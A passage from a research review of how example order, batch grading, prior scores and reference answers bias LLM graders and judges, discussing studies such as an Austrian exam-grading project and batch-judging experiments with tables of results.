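In *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate 200 sentences from film reviews on a scale from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). Each prompt contained the same 25 examples, five for each rating, in one of four orders: original, lowest to highest, highest to lowest, or random. The first column of figures shows how many of the 200 ratings differed across the four orders. The second shows how many changed between two runs of an identical prompt with the temperature raised to 0.7.

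| Model | Changed with the order | Changed between identical runs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.0% | 4.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 12.0% | 13.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 18.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 5.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 24.0% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 24.5% | 6.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 29.0% | 7.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 30.0% | 13.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30.5% | 16.0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 33.0% | 6.0% |

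The columns are not directly comparable. The order test gave each rating more chances to change, because it compared four orders rather than two identical runs, but it also used a temperature of 0, which makes ratings steadier. Wang and colleagues attribute every change in the order test to the order, but they did not repeat identical prompts at that temperature, and hosted models' outputs can vary slightly even at 0. For Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.7-Plus, ordinary variation might explain much of the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is the most convincing case, because none of its 200 ratings changed between identical runs but 36 changed with the order.

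So GPT-3.5 was still sensitive to order. It is unclear whether these changes are recency bias, because Wang and colleagues report how often ratings changed but not in which direction. Comparing the average ratings under the two orders would have helped, since the lowest-to-highest order ends with five "very positive" examples and the reverse order ends with five "very negative" ones.

They also ran a smaller model, Qwen3 8B. Cutting the examples from five per rating to one reduced the share of its ratings that differed between a random order and the lowest-to-highest order by 17 percentage points, and by 7 for the highest-to-lowest order. This seems to contradict Chung and colleagues, who found that order matters less in classification as examples accumulate. But Chung and colleagues compared random orders, whereas a sorted list of 25 ends with five examples of the same rating in a row and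 a sorted list of five ends with only one.

Merging the five ratings into three reduced the same two figures by 32 and 26 points. Part of that reduction is mechanical, because a move from "positive" to "very positive" no longer counts as a change. Yoshida's three-level QWK would have hidden some changes in the same way.

Other recent studies also vary the graded examples. In *Criteria for Demonstration Examples for LLM Assessment of Science Essays*, Sheikhi Karizaki, Li and Passonneau had GPT-4o decide whether school essays contained particular ideas about physics. They tried 60 combinations of example essays and found fairly consistent results, with accuracy reaching 87% for the best combination. Every combination had two essays that contained the idea followed by one that did not, so the comparison could not show whether the last example made GPT-4o more likely to answer that an idea was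 missing. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a test that changes the score attached to a reference answer, but it uses only one such answer and so cannot measure the effect of order. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (2026) mentions a skew towards the latest reference texts and tests graded texts in several orders, including best to worst and worst to best.

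Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, show that newer models still adjust their marks to graded examples. They had GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and three other models mark 55 scripts of five short physics essays each. Without examples, the models marked more harshly than people did and their marks varied more. Adding graded examples brought the average mark close to the human average, but the models then used a narrower range of marks than the human markers did. Even with examples, the models' rankings of the scripts had almost no relation to the human marks. The study compared marking with and without examples, so its results do not show which example had the most influence.

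The mix of labels also matters, at least in a small LLM judge. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B four examples marked "Yes" or "No", then had it accept or reject answers to questions about videos. On one dataset, human annotators accepted 56.5% of the answers. The judge accepted 58% after one "Yes" and three "No" examples, about 55% after two of each, and 86% after three "Yes" and one "No". The pattern was the same on a second dataset, where the judge's acceptance rate jumped to 83% after three "Yes" examples and one "No", while humans accepted 63.5%.

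Ahmad and colleagues attribute the one-sided jump to the judge's existing tendency to accept answers, so that examples marked "Yes" add to the tendency while examples marked "No" first have to cancel it. Their figures give this explanation little support, because the judge accepted about as many answers as the annotators did when the examples were balanced. The explanation also doesn't fit all of Yoshida's results. The November version of GPT-3.5 scored too low and responded more to low last examples than to high ones, as the explanation predicts, but the June version scored too high and also responded slightly more to low ones.

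Recency bias could also have affected their results. They kept each set of examples in a fixed order, but the sets contained different examples, and a set with three "Yes" verdicts is more likely to end on "Yes". The set that caused the jump also had a different mix of question types. Repeating the test with the same four examples, putting each label last in turn, would separate the two biases, as Yoshida's regression did.

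## What exam-grading projects report about reference texts

Researchers who build a grader for a real exam rarely set out to test example order, but some notice its effects while trying to make their prompts work. The most detailed account is *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (March 2026), in which Jonas Kubesch, Lena Huber and Clemens Havas tried to grade Austria's school-leaving exam in German. Their model's grades leaned towards the last text it was given, as Yoshida's controlled experiment would predict. Other grading projects give a better idea of how much such texts help.

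### Grading the Austrian exams

Each exam consists of two texts, such as a literary interpretation and a letter to the editor. A human examiner graded both texts for content, structure, style and language norms, from 1 (best) to 5 (fail), and these grades determine the final grade. The exam authority supplied 173 exams, of which 101 were typed and had complete grades.

Kubesch and colleagues started with four open-weight models, but three of them did badly in early tests. Mixtral 8x7B gave almost every text a 3, and DeepSeek-R1 32B never gave anything better than a 3. Both failed to return a usable answer for more than 40% of the exams. Qwen3 30B was too strict. Only Llama 3.3 70B went through all the tests.

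When Llama had only the rubric, its grades clustered in the middle of the scale, and it never gave a 1. The researchers then added reference texts, which were exams with the examiner's grades. They tried using the texts most similar to the new exam, similar texts that covered every grade, and a fixed set for each task with the best text, an average one and the worst.

At first they put the reference texts and grades into the prompt together. Later they switched to turns:

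1. The model reads a reference text and guesses its grades.
2. The next message gives the correct grades.
3. After several such rounds, the model grades the new exam with the whole exchange still in its prompt.

The idea was that the model would learn from its mistakes and adjust its standard.

### What changed with the order

Presenting the reference texts in turns worked badly when a search had picked similar texts for each exam. Very good or very bad texts often misled the model, "skewing the results towards the latest reference texts". The researchers then used texts that had the same grade in all four categories and tried several orders.

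| Order of the grades | Last grade | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5 (fail) | Grades too harsh |
| 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 | 1 (best) | Grades too generous |
| 1, 5, 2, 4, 3 | 3 | Worse on good and bad texts |
| 1, 5, 3 | 3 | Worse on good and bad texts |

All four results are consistent with scores being pulled towards the grade of the last example. The paper does not explain why the mixed orders did worse on good and bad texts, but both orders end with an example graded 3. A pull towards 3 would lower the scores of good texts and raise those of bad ones, while barely affecting average ones. The mixed orders were meant to remove the skew, but they may only have moved it to the middle of the scale.

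The fixed set of a best, an average and a worst text worked better than the retrieved texts. Kubesch and colleagues credit the solid, constant range of grades it gave the model. A fixed set also makes any bias from the last text roughly the same for every exam. Suppose one exam deserves a 2 and another a 3, on a scale where lower is better, and the last reference text can move a grade by one point. If both prompts end with the same failed text, the exams get a 3 and a 4, which is too harsh but keeps them in the right order. If the search puts a failed text last for the better exam and an excellent one last for the weaker exam, they get a 3 and a 2, and the weaker exam comes out ahead. An examiner could correct the harshness by improving every grade by one point, but no single correction applied to all the grades would restore the right order.

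For the full tests, the researchers kept the best-to-worst order because it had given the most stable results. Stable results can still be biased, though. This order always ends with a failing text, and the researchers had found it too harsh when they used five texts.

### Agreement with the examiner

The table shows how well Llama's final grades matched the examiner's. The counts of exact matches follow from the percentages in the paper.

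| Reference texts | How the model saw them | QWK | Exact matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Rubric only | 0.29 | 21 of 101 (20.8%) |
| The most similar text | All at once | 0.48 | 24 of 78 (30.8%) |
| Five similar texts, one per grade | All at once | 0.46 | 28 of 97 (28.9%) |
| Fixed best, average and worst | All at once | 0.46 | 28 of 100 (28.0%) |
| Fixed best, average and worst | In turns | 0.40 | 26 of 101 (25.7%) |
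| One text per grade, best to worst | In turns | 0.25 | 18 of 80 (22.5%) |
| Three texts for the longer task, five for the shorter | In turns | 0.43 | 25 of 101 (24.8%) |
| Fixed best, average and worst, with step-by-step reasoning | In turns | 0.23 | 19 of 58 (32.8%) |

Picking one of the five grades at random would match the examiner's grade about 20% of the time, so none of these settings is close to usable, and the researchers agree.

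The settings are hard to rank because they cover different numbers of exams. The highest share of exact matches, 32.8%, comes from only 58 exams. Even with 101 exams, an accuracy of 26% has a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points, which is larger than most of the gaps in the table.

Showing the three fixed texts in separate turns instead of all at once lowered QWK for the final grade from 0.46 to 0.40. But on the longer task, it raised QWK for structure from 0.23 to 0.49 and also improved it for content and style. The researchers prefer separate turns because Llama then used the whole scale, including grades of 1 and 5.

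Five reference texts ordered from best to worst gave slightly worse results than no reference texts. A general downward shift in scores could cause this if the model wasn't too generous to begin with. But the three-text set also ended with a fail and did better, so the last grade can't be the whole explanation.

### How much weight the order results can bear

The paper gives no figures for the different orders, so the shift between ending the examples on a fail and ending them on a top grade could be a tenth of a grade or a whole one. The comparisons also come from trial runs on a small part of the dataset. Publishing the average grade under each order, for the same exams, would have shown the size of the effect with almost no extra work.

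Most of the results come from a single run, but the table happens to show how much scores can vary between runs. For the longer task, the setting that mixed three and five texts used the same three texts as the fixed set. As described, the prompt for that task should therefore have been the same in both runs. QWK for content was almost identical (0.49 and 0.50), but for language norms it was 0.50 in one run and 0.36 in the other. That difference of 0.14 is about as large as many of the differences between settings.

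In their physics marking study, Yeadon and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3.2 mark 60 essay scripts six times each at a temperature of 0, and no script got the same total every time. The marks typically varied by about 3 points out of 100, and by as much as 15 for some scripts. In a single run, an order effect of a few points could easily be missed, or appear where there is none.

Only one person graded each Austrian exam. This makes the QWK and accuracy figures less trustworthy, since another examiner might have agreed more or less with the model. It matters less for the order effect, which can be measured by comparing the model's grades under two orders without knowing the correct grade.

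The cause is harder to identify because the model sees its own guess and a correction as well as each text and its grade. Llama avoided extreme grades, so it probably graded the failed text too leniently and was then told that the answer was 5. It might have marked the next exam more harshly because the last grade was poor, or because the correction showed that it had been too lenient. The reverse applies when the best text comes last, and a final text graded 3 would mostly confirm the model's habit of giving 3s. Both explanations therefore predict every row of the order table. Running the same orders without the guesses would help to separate them.

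The two sorted orders also contain a trend. After the grades 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, a model might predict another poor grade because the grades have been getting steadily worse. The researchers did not test an order such as 2, 4, 1, 3, 5, which ends on a fail without a steady decline.

The Austrian study is still useful evidence that an effect in the same direction as Yoshida's can appear in a different language, with a newer open model and a real exam. It can't show how strong the effect is or whether plain examples would have produced it.

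### Closer marks without a better ranking

If the order of reference texts can distort grades, one option is to leave them out. Whether to do so depends on how much they help, and the physics essays that Yeadon and colleagues collected at Durham University are a good test of that. Five people had marked each script. Five scripts, ranging from near the bottom to near the top of the human marks, served as references, and five models marked the rest. The error and rank correlation below are for the average of the five models' marks.

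| What the models received | Average mark | Standard deviation | Mean error | Rank correlation with human marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Essay only | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.4 | 0.09 |
| Essay and marking guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.9 | −0.04 |
| Essay, guidance and five graded scripts | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 0.03 |

The human average was 66.3. The guidance barely helped, but the graded scripts cut the error by three-quarters. An error of 3.2 marks is less than half the typical gap of 6.8 marks between two human markers.

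A program that ignored the essays could have matched these apparently excellent results. The reference scripts had average marks of 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20 per essay, or 61 to 71 out of 100 for a script. The lowest was at about the 5th percentile and the highest at about the 95th. If the marks follow a bell curve, that range implies a standard deviation of about 3 marks. Giving every script the human average would then produce a mean error of about 2.4 marks, lower than the models' error. The models could have achieved most of their improvement by staying close to the marks in the prompt.

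The human marks also contained little consistent ranking to learn. The average rank correlation between two human markers was only 0.05, so they barely agreed on which scripts were better. When given no graded scripts, DeepSeek-V3.2 ranked the scripts quite consistently from run to run (a correlation of 0.82), but the human marks did not support its ranking.

The five graded scripts always appeared in order from lowest to highest mark. Any bias toward the last script's mark would have been small, because that mark was less than one point out of 20 above the average of the five.

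In a harsher test of how much models rely on a reference, the same study used 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The researchers supplied either the correct solution or one they had deliberately corrupted, for example by a factor of ten. With no solution, the average of the models' marks was off by 12.7% of the available marks. The correct solution reduced this error to 8.3%, and the false one raised it to 31.6%. The false solution had much less effect on the order of the marks, whose rank correlation with human marks fell from 0.85 without a solution to 0.77 with a false one.

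### Examples that did improve the ranking

Graded examples can have a larger effect when human markers agree. In *Using Evidence-Centered Design to Guide Prompt Engineering in Measurement*, Xiong, Tang and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B score stories by American pupils in grades 6 to 8. Two trained raters had scored each story from 0 to 4, with a quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) of at least 0.94 between them. The few-shot prompts contained five examples, one for each score.

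| Prompt | QWK without examples | QWK with examples | Rank correlation without | Rank correlation with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 0.63 to 0.64 | 0.69 to 0.71 | 0.72 to 0.74 | 0.75 to 0.76 |
| Structured prompt, with the example scores explained | 0.68 to 0.73 | 0.81 to 0.89 | 0.75 to 0.77 | 0.83 to 0.89 |

Examples with only a score improved the ranking slightly. The gain was much larger with the structured prompt, which gave the evidence for each example's score and an explanation based on the rubric, as in the training of human raters.

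Besides having more reliable human scores than the physics essays, these examples covered the whole scale rather than a tenth of it, so they showed the model more clearly what separates good work from bad. Xiong and colleagues did not vary the order of their examples, and reordering them might change the scores their best prompt produces.

A small fixed set of example essays often seems to be enough. Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, replaced the 10 to 18 examples in an essay-scoring guide with one high, one medium and one low essay. They tested GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B on three essay tasks and measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares how two graders order pairs of essays. Tau changed by no more than 0.015 in five of the six comparisons. In the other, GPT-4o on one task, tau fell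 from 0.44 to 0.39.

Results for short answers are less consistent. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (2026) tested GPT-4o on biology answers with two to ten examples and got the best agreement with ten. Hardy (2026), in *Autoscoring Anticlimax*, cites an earlier study in which adding examples improved none of the GPT models and made many results worse. In a bioinformatics course, *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models* (2025) found that models were too generous when given graded examples without a rubric, and that examples and a rubric together worked best.

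### One scored reference for an LLM judge

Lail and Markham (2026) tested a single scored reference in *On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques*. They used RewardBench 2, a benchmark that gives a judge four answers to the same question, one of which is better than the rest. GPT-5.4 scored each answer separately from 1 to 10 and was counted as correct only if the best answer scored higher than each of the other three. The reference was an answer to a different question, and GPT-5.4 itself had assigned its score.

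| Reference in the prompt | Accuracy with one score per answer | Accuracy with the average of eight scores |
|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 81.5% |
| A good answer | 72.4% | 81.0% |
| A poor answer | 73.8% | 81.7% |
| One of each | 72.8% | 81.5% |
| An answer from another category of question | 72.4% | 81.7% |

A reference added about 1 to 2 percentage points when the judge gave one score, and almost nothing when the researchers averaged eight scores. Ties may explain part of the difference. With one score per answer and no reference, about a fifth of the questions ended in a tie, which counted as wrong. Averaging cut that to 4.5%, leaving fewer ties for a reference to break.

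The benchmark is badly suited to detecting whether a reference pulls scores towards its own. All four answers to a question were scored next to the same reference, so if a poor reference lowered every score by a point, the same answer would still win. Lail and Markham varied the quality of the reference, which is close to the right experiment, but they report accuracy and not whether the scores rose or fell.

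An exam board can't ignore a shift in scores, because a mark has to mean the same thing for every candidate. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) found two models whose rankings of essays matched human markers' rankings equally well, but whose scores for the same essays differed by up to 219 points out of 1,000. Averaging repeated scores made each model more consistent but not more accurate. Calibrating a model against 30 to 100 human-graded essays removed most of the error that calibration could remove. If calibration happens after the model gives its scores, the human-graded essays never enter the prompt, so their order can't affect the result.

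## Experiments with earlier scores and other answers in the same prompt

A scoring prompt can include other material besides graded examples. To save money, a grader may ask for scores on 25 answers at once, and an automated system may include the score that an earlier draft received. Experiments with such prompts show that a score can easily depend on what else is in the prompt, but each design differs from a set of examples graded by people.

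| Design | What the model sees besides the text it is scoring | Main difference from graded examples |
|---|---|---|
| Batch grading | Other texts that also need scores | The model writes the neighbours' scores itself |
| Prior score | A score from a supposed earlier evaluation | The score belongs to the same text, and the researchers picked it at random |
| Scored reference | One answer to the same question, with a score | A single reference has no order to rearrange |
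| Several qualities at once | The model's scores for other qualities of the text | Every score concerns the same text |
| Continuing chat | Earlier submissions and the model's grades for them | No person graded the earlier work |

### Twenty-five answers in one prompt

*Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) is the most thorough test of batch grading. It used three tasks with 2,000 items each: judging how harmful a social media comment is, marking short science answers as incorrect, partial or correct, and rating reviews from one to five stars. Five open-weight models with 4 to 9 billion parameters graded every item alone and in random batches of 25. In a batch, the model reads all 25 texts and then writes its verdicts in order, so its twelfth verdict can depend on the other 24 texts and the 11 verdicts it has already written.

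One pupil wrote, "His optimum condition is in his range of tolerance", which the human marker accepted as correct. The smallest of the five models also marked the answer correct when grading it on its own. In three random batches, it marked the same answer partially correct twice and correct once, each time assigning its grade a probability of at least 85%.

To measure how common this was, Xie and Alanwar turned each verdict into a yes-or-no decision, such as whether an answer was correct. They regrouped the same items into new random batches and counted the decisions that changed. For comparison, they made trivial changes to the prompt, such as renaming the items' labels or rewording the instruction. The "trivial" columns below give the largest of these effects.

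| Model | Harm: new batches | Harm: trivial change | Short answers: new batches | Short answers: trivial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 13.3% | 4.6% | 12.9% | 4.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 15.5% | 6.2% | 11.7% | 4.6% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 13.0% | 4.4% | 10.7% | 4.2% |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 15.7% | 5.9% | 21.7% | 8.4% |
| GLM-4 9B | 16.2% | 6.5% | 15.6% | 8.0% |

Four larger models, with 14 to 32 billion parameters, changed 6% to 15% of their decisions, which was 4.2 to 9.1 percentage points more than after a trivial change. Larger models were therefore somewhat less affected, though none of the nine models is close to the strongest commercial ones. Even with only five items in a prompt, 9% to 16% of decisions differed from those the models made when judging each item alone.

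Star ratings were much more stable. New batches changed the written rating of 16% to 21% of reviews, but most of these moved to a neighbouring rating on the same side of the cut-off, so only 2.9% to 3.9% of decisions changed. This task was easy for the models, whereas marking short answers leaves more room for doubt.

### Order, slot and membership

Putting an item in a new random batch changes which other items share its prompt (membership), the order of those items, and the item's own position (slot). Xie and Alanwar separated these effects by building batches that changed some of the three and held the rest fixed.

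| Batch | Order of neighbours | Slot | Membership |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: neighbours reordered around the item | Changes | Same | Same |
| B: whole batch reordered | Changes | Changes | Same |
| C: new neighbours around the item | Changes | Same | Changes |
| D: new random batch | Changes | Changes | Changes |

Batches B and D both change the order and the slot, so subtracting B's effect from D's gives the effect of membership. Subtracting C's effect from D's gives the effect of the slot in the same way, and A measures the order directly. Any remaining effect is an interaction, meaning some neighbours matter more when the item is in certain slots.

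Xie and Alanwar applied this to an estimated underlying score, a continuous value assumed to precede the model's verdict. On harm and short answers, the order of the other items in the batch accounted for 42% to 69% of the difference in this score between two random batches. The item's own position accounted for 9% to 32%, and which other items were in the batch accounted for 1% to 25%. A follow-up that graded every batch in nine orders narrowed this last range to 11% to 22%.

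Order was therefore the largest part, and this is the finding most relevant to graded examples. However, batch A moves about 20 neighbours at once, so a decision may change because of the item just before it, an item ten places back or the pattern as a whole. The result shows that decisions depend on order, but it does not show that the latest item pulls the next decision.

Reordering the neighbours changed only 4.0% of decisions in the first slot, compared with 9.9% to 11.8% in the other slots tested. The model's own earlier verdicts may explain the difference, because it has read every text by the time it writes its first verdict but has no earlier verdicts to follow.

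### Why small shifts change many decisions

The new batches changed up to a fifth of the decisions but barely affected AUROC, a standard measure of accuracy. AUROC is the chance that a model scores a random item that humans labeled positive above a random item they labeled negative. It changed by −0.033 to +0.010 between single items and batches, so an exam board that checked only this measure would probably approve the batches.

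The reason is that a decision depends on which side of a cut-off a score falls. Suppose the underlying scores follow a bell curve, and let $D$ be 1 minus the correlation between the items' scores in two different contexts. When $D$ is small, Xie and Alanwar show that

$$\text{share of decisions changed} \approx \frac{\sqrt{2D}}{\pi}\, e^{-h^2/2}$$

where $h$ is the distance of the cut-off from the average score, in standard deviations. With the cut-off at the average, $h$ is 0 and the last factor is 1.

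Take a context that contributes just 1% of the variance in scores, so that $D = 0.01$:

1. An item's scores in the two contexts differ by a typical 0.11 standard deviations.
2. Near the middle of a bell curve, a strip one-tenth of a standard deviation wide contains about 4% of the items.
3. A shift of 0.11 therefore carries about 4.5% of the items across the cut-off.

The number of items close enough to the threshold to cross it grows with the size of the shift, which is the square root of its variance. Raising the context's share of the variance from 1% to 10% therefore roughly triples the share of decisions that change, to 14.4%. The loss of AUROC is proportional to the variance itself, so it stays tiny while the shift is small. Essay scoring has the same problem at a pass mark and at every boundary between whole-number grades.

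Frohmann, Alavi and colleagues (2026), in *Equal Ranking Quality, Different Decisions*, found a similar gap in search, where a model scores several passages together and keeps those above a cut-off. Five trained scorers ranked passages almost equally well, but after a reordering, the sets of passages they kept overlapped by only 0.66 to 0.84, where 1 means identical.

### Swapping the earlier verdicts and the texts

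A neighbouring item's text can influence the model's verdict on a target item, and so can the verdict the model has already given that neighbour. To separate these two effects, Xie and Alanwar stopped the model just before it wrote the target's verdict, edited what came before, and let it continue.

| Edit | Target decisions changed |
|---|---|
| Verdicts from another batch, original texts | 7–23% |
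| Texts from another batch, original verdicts | 9–26% |
| Both from another batch | 9–22% |
| Earlier verdicts lowered by one level | 8–54% |
| Earlier verdicts shuffled among the neighbours | 5–19% |
| Earlier verdicts replaced with those the neighbours got alone | 2–12% |

Both the earlier verdicts and the earlier texts affect the model's decisions, but swapping both changed no more decisions than swapping only one. This may be partly because swapping only one leaves verdicts that don't match the texts. Xie and Alanwar found that such mismatches tended to make the model less certain.

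Shuffling the verdicts is the edit most like reordering graded examples, because it keeps the same scores in the prompt but changes their positions. However, it also attaches them to the wrong texts, whereas a fair reordering moves each text with its score. The percentages also include changes in either direction, so when the earlier verdicts were lowered by a level, the target's verdict could have fallen with them or risen by contrast. A direct test of recency would compare the effect of lowering only the verdict just before the target with that of lowering only a much earlier one.

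### What voting over nine orders leaves

One possible remedy is to grade the same batch in several orders and take the majority verdict. Xie and Alanwar tried this on two sets of random batches and checked how many decisions still differed between the sets. With three orders, 71% to 76% of the original disagreements remained. With five, 60% to 69% remained, and with nine, which requires grading each batch nine times, 52% to 60% remained.

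Voting over several orders reduces disagreements slowly for two reasons. First, reordering a batch doesn't change which answers are in it, so the effect of membership remains however many orders the grader tries. Second, the number of changed decisions falls roughly with the square root of the variance from the context. Averaging nine independent scores divides that variance by nine but the number of changed decisions by only about three. A majority vote does worse than an average because it ignores how far each score was from the cut-off. Xie and Alanwar's model predicts that nine votes would leave 42% to 45% of the disagreements even if membership had no effect.

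A few-shot prompt with a fixed set of examples avoids the first problem, since only the order varies and reordering covers that. The second problem would remain, so voting over orders should reduce the effect of example order more slowly than one might hope.

Voting over different batches also does not remove the systematic shifts that batching causes in many verdicts. The majority verdict from 15 random batches still disagreed with single-item grading on 8.4% to 17.8% of decisions, compared with 10.9% to 19.8% for one batch. For example, Qwen3 4B marked 43% of short answers correct when grading them one at a time and 34% when grading them in batches. These shifts did not always make grading less accurate. In four of the ten combinations of model and task, the batch majority matched the human label more often than the single-item verdict did when the two disagreed.

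Scoring passages in batches can improve a ranking. In *Batched Self-Consistency Improves LLM Relevance Assessment and Ranking*, Korikov, Du and colleagues (2025) had three commercial models score how relevant legal and other passages were to a query. On the legal passages, averaging scores over 15 rounds raised GPT-4o's ranking quality from 44.9% to 46.8% when it read one passage at a time, and from 43.8% to 51.3% when it read batches of 30 that were reshuffled each round. Reshuffling changed which passages shared a batch as well as their order, so averaging evened out the effects of both.

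Korikov and colleagues also found strong effects of position. When they kept the passages in the search engine's order but split them into smaller batches, scores could jump at the start of each batch. In batches of 90, the models barely distinguished relevant passages from irrelevant ones towards the end. These effects come from position alone and would occur even if no passage influenced its neighbour's score. When models choose between options, the position they favour can also depend on the options' quality. *Fragile Preferences* (Yin, Vardi and Choudhary, 2025) found that models favoured the first of several strong options but a later one when all were weak.

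For ambiguous items, Xie and Alanwar recommend putting one item in each prompt or using an attention mask that hides the other items. Using one item per prompt need not cost much more if the provider stores the shared instructions and charges less for reusing them. Graded examples can go in that shared part. Any bias from their order would then be roughly the same for every essay, as with the fixed reference texts in the Austrian study.

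### A random score from an earlier round

Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, studied prompts that include a previous score for the text itself. Such scores often remain in a prompt when one model writes a draft, another scores it and the first revises it until it passes.

The researchers used 20 fixed texts, five each from summarisation, code review, creative writing and factual questions. Eight models scored them from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. The first version of the prompt gave no history, the second described the text as a revision, and the third also gave an attempt number and a prior score drawn at random from 0 to just under 4. The table compares the third version with the first.

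| Model | Change in average score | Change in share of passes, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.71 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.41 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.27 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.25 | −3.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | −0.23 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.07 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.03 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.01 | +4.2 |

The drop was statistically clear for every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Claude's drop was the largest but also the least precisely estimated, with a 95% interval from −1.14 to −0.25, because there were only 20 texts and the effect varied between them. Gemma's number of passes fell more than DeepSeek's even though its average score fell only a quarter as much, which can happen when many scores are just above the pass mark.

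These results don't show that the number alone lowered the scores. The third prompt also contained the attempt number and the word "revision", and every prior score was a fail. A model could reasonably treat a fail as evidence of a weak text, since nothing in the prompt revealed that the score was random. A human marker who saw a colleague's fail might do the same. The experiment also didn't test whether high prior scores would raise a grade.

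If the number itself anchors the grade, a prior score of 1 should lower the grade more than one of 3.9. Kapetanovic and colleagues tested this with GPT-4.1 on two texts and found different results for each.

On a piece of creative writing, the average score fell from 5.00 without history to 4.80 with the revision label and 4.36 with the full block. Without history, the first digit of GPT-4.1's score was probably a 5. With the full block it was almost certainly a 4, whether the prior score was 1, 2, 3 or 3.9. The researchers describe this as a threshold-like response, in which the presence of the block matters but the size of the prior score hardly does. However, the first digit is a coarse measure. The average of 4.36 shows that GPT-4.1 was using decimals, and these could have changed with the prior score while the first digit stayed at 4.

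The size of the prior score did matter when GPT-4.1 scored a summary. Each extra point in the prior score raised the model's score by 0.27, so a prior score of 3.9 instead of 1 would add almost 0.8. This is clear assimilation to a number, but the result comes from one model and one text.

### Warnings and step-by-step reasoning

Kapetanovic and colleagues used the same summary to test two remedies. In one, they told GPT-4.1 to disregard prior scores, attempt numbers and revision labels. In the other, they told it to analyse each criterion separately, with evidence, before giving a score.

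| Added instruction | Score without history | Score with history | Difference | Effect of one extra point in the prior score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | 3.82 | −0.43 | +0.27 |
| Warning | 4.50 | 4.04 | −0.46 | −0.01 |
| Step-by-step analysis | 4.46 | 3.83 | −0.63 | +0.51 |

With the warning, the score no longer depended on the size of the number, but the overall drop was as large as before. The warning also raised the score by a quarter of a point in prompts without a history. Someone who compared only the prompts with a history would see the score rise from 3.82 to 4.04 and might wrongly conclude that the warning had removed half the bias. Step-by-step analysis increased both the drop and the dependence on the number.

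The warning worked better in a second test, in which GPT-4.1 classified business messages as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. The researchers took 219 messages that an older system had classified correctly and inserted a wrong label as the earlier verdict.

| Added instruction | Accuracy without a planted label | Accuracy with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76.3% | 68.5% |
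| Warning | 74.4% | 74.4% |
| Step-by-step analysis | 68.0% | 62.6% |

With the warning, the wrong label caused no net loss of accuracy. Step-by-step analysis again did not protect the model from the wrong label, and it lowered accuracy even when no label was planted. The older system had mislabeled another 222 messages. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these when it was not shown the old label and 11.3% when it was.

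A warning may therefore work for categories but not for scores, though the difference could equally come from the tasks. The test on scores used only one text, and both tests used only one model. Leaving out an irrelevant earlier score avoids the problem, as Kapetanovic and colleagues advise. That advice doesn't work for graded examples, because their scores are meant to influence the model.

### Scores that move towards a neighbour

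*Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* also found assimilation when it tested the effect of reference answers. Five judge models scored answers from 1 to 5, with or without one reference answer to the same question. The benchmarks supplied the references worth 5, and GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote and checked new ones for each lower score. When the reference had a score from 1 to 4, three of the judges (DeepSeek-V3 and two sizes of Qwen3) tended to give scores close to the reference's. A reference worth 5 did not have this effect, and it produced the best agreement with human graders.

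The text and the score changed together in this test, so the pull could come from a mediocre answer, the number 3 beside it, or both. The same is true of most graded examples. The researchers began the work after noticing that adding one real 4-point answer to the prompt of a model judging financial advice shifted its scores for unrelated answers. They give no figures for that case and don't say in which direction the scores moved.

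A model's own earlier scores can have a similar effect. In *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024) had GPT-4 score news summaries for coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance in a single answer. Its scores for coherence and consistency had a correlation of 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human experts. The high correlation alone doesn't prove that one score influenced the other, because a model that can't distinguish the two qualities would give similar scores for both even in separate prompts.

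Changing when the model scores one quality gives better evidence. When GPT-3.5 scored coherence first, its agreement with experts (Kendall's tau) was 0.400, compared with 0.359 when coherence came third and 0.368 when it came fourth. The drop is small, but the summaries and the question were the same, so the earlier scores probably interfered. In both experiments, the influence came from other scores for the same summary, so it resembles a halo effect more than the influence of the previous essay.

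### Scores that move away from a neighbour

Contrast appeared when models judged several passages in the same batch. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked older models to rate how well passages answered a search query, from 0 to 3. Each batch began with four or eight passages that human assessors had rated either all 0 or all 3. The passages that followed were the same in both versions, and the assessors had rated them all 2.

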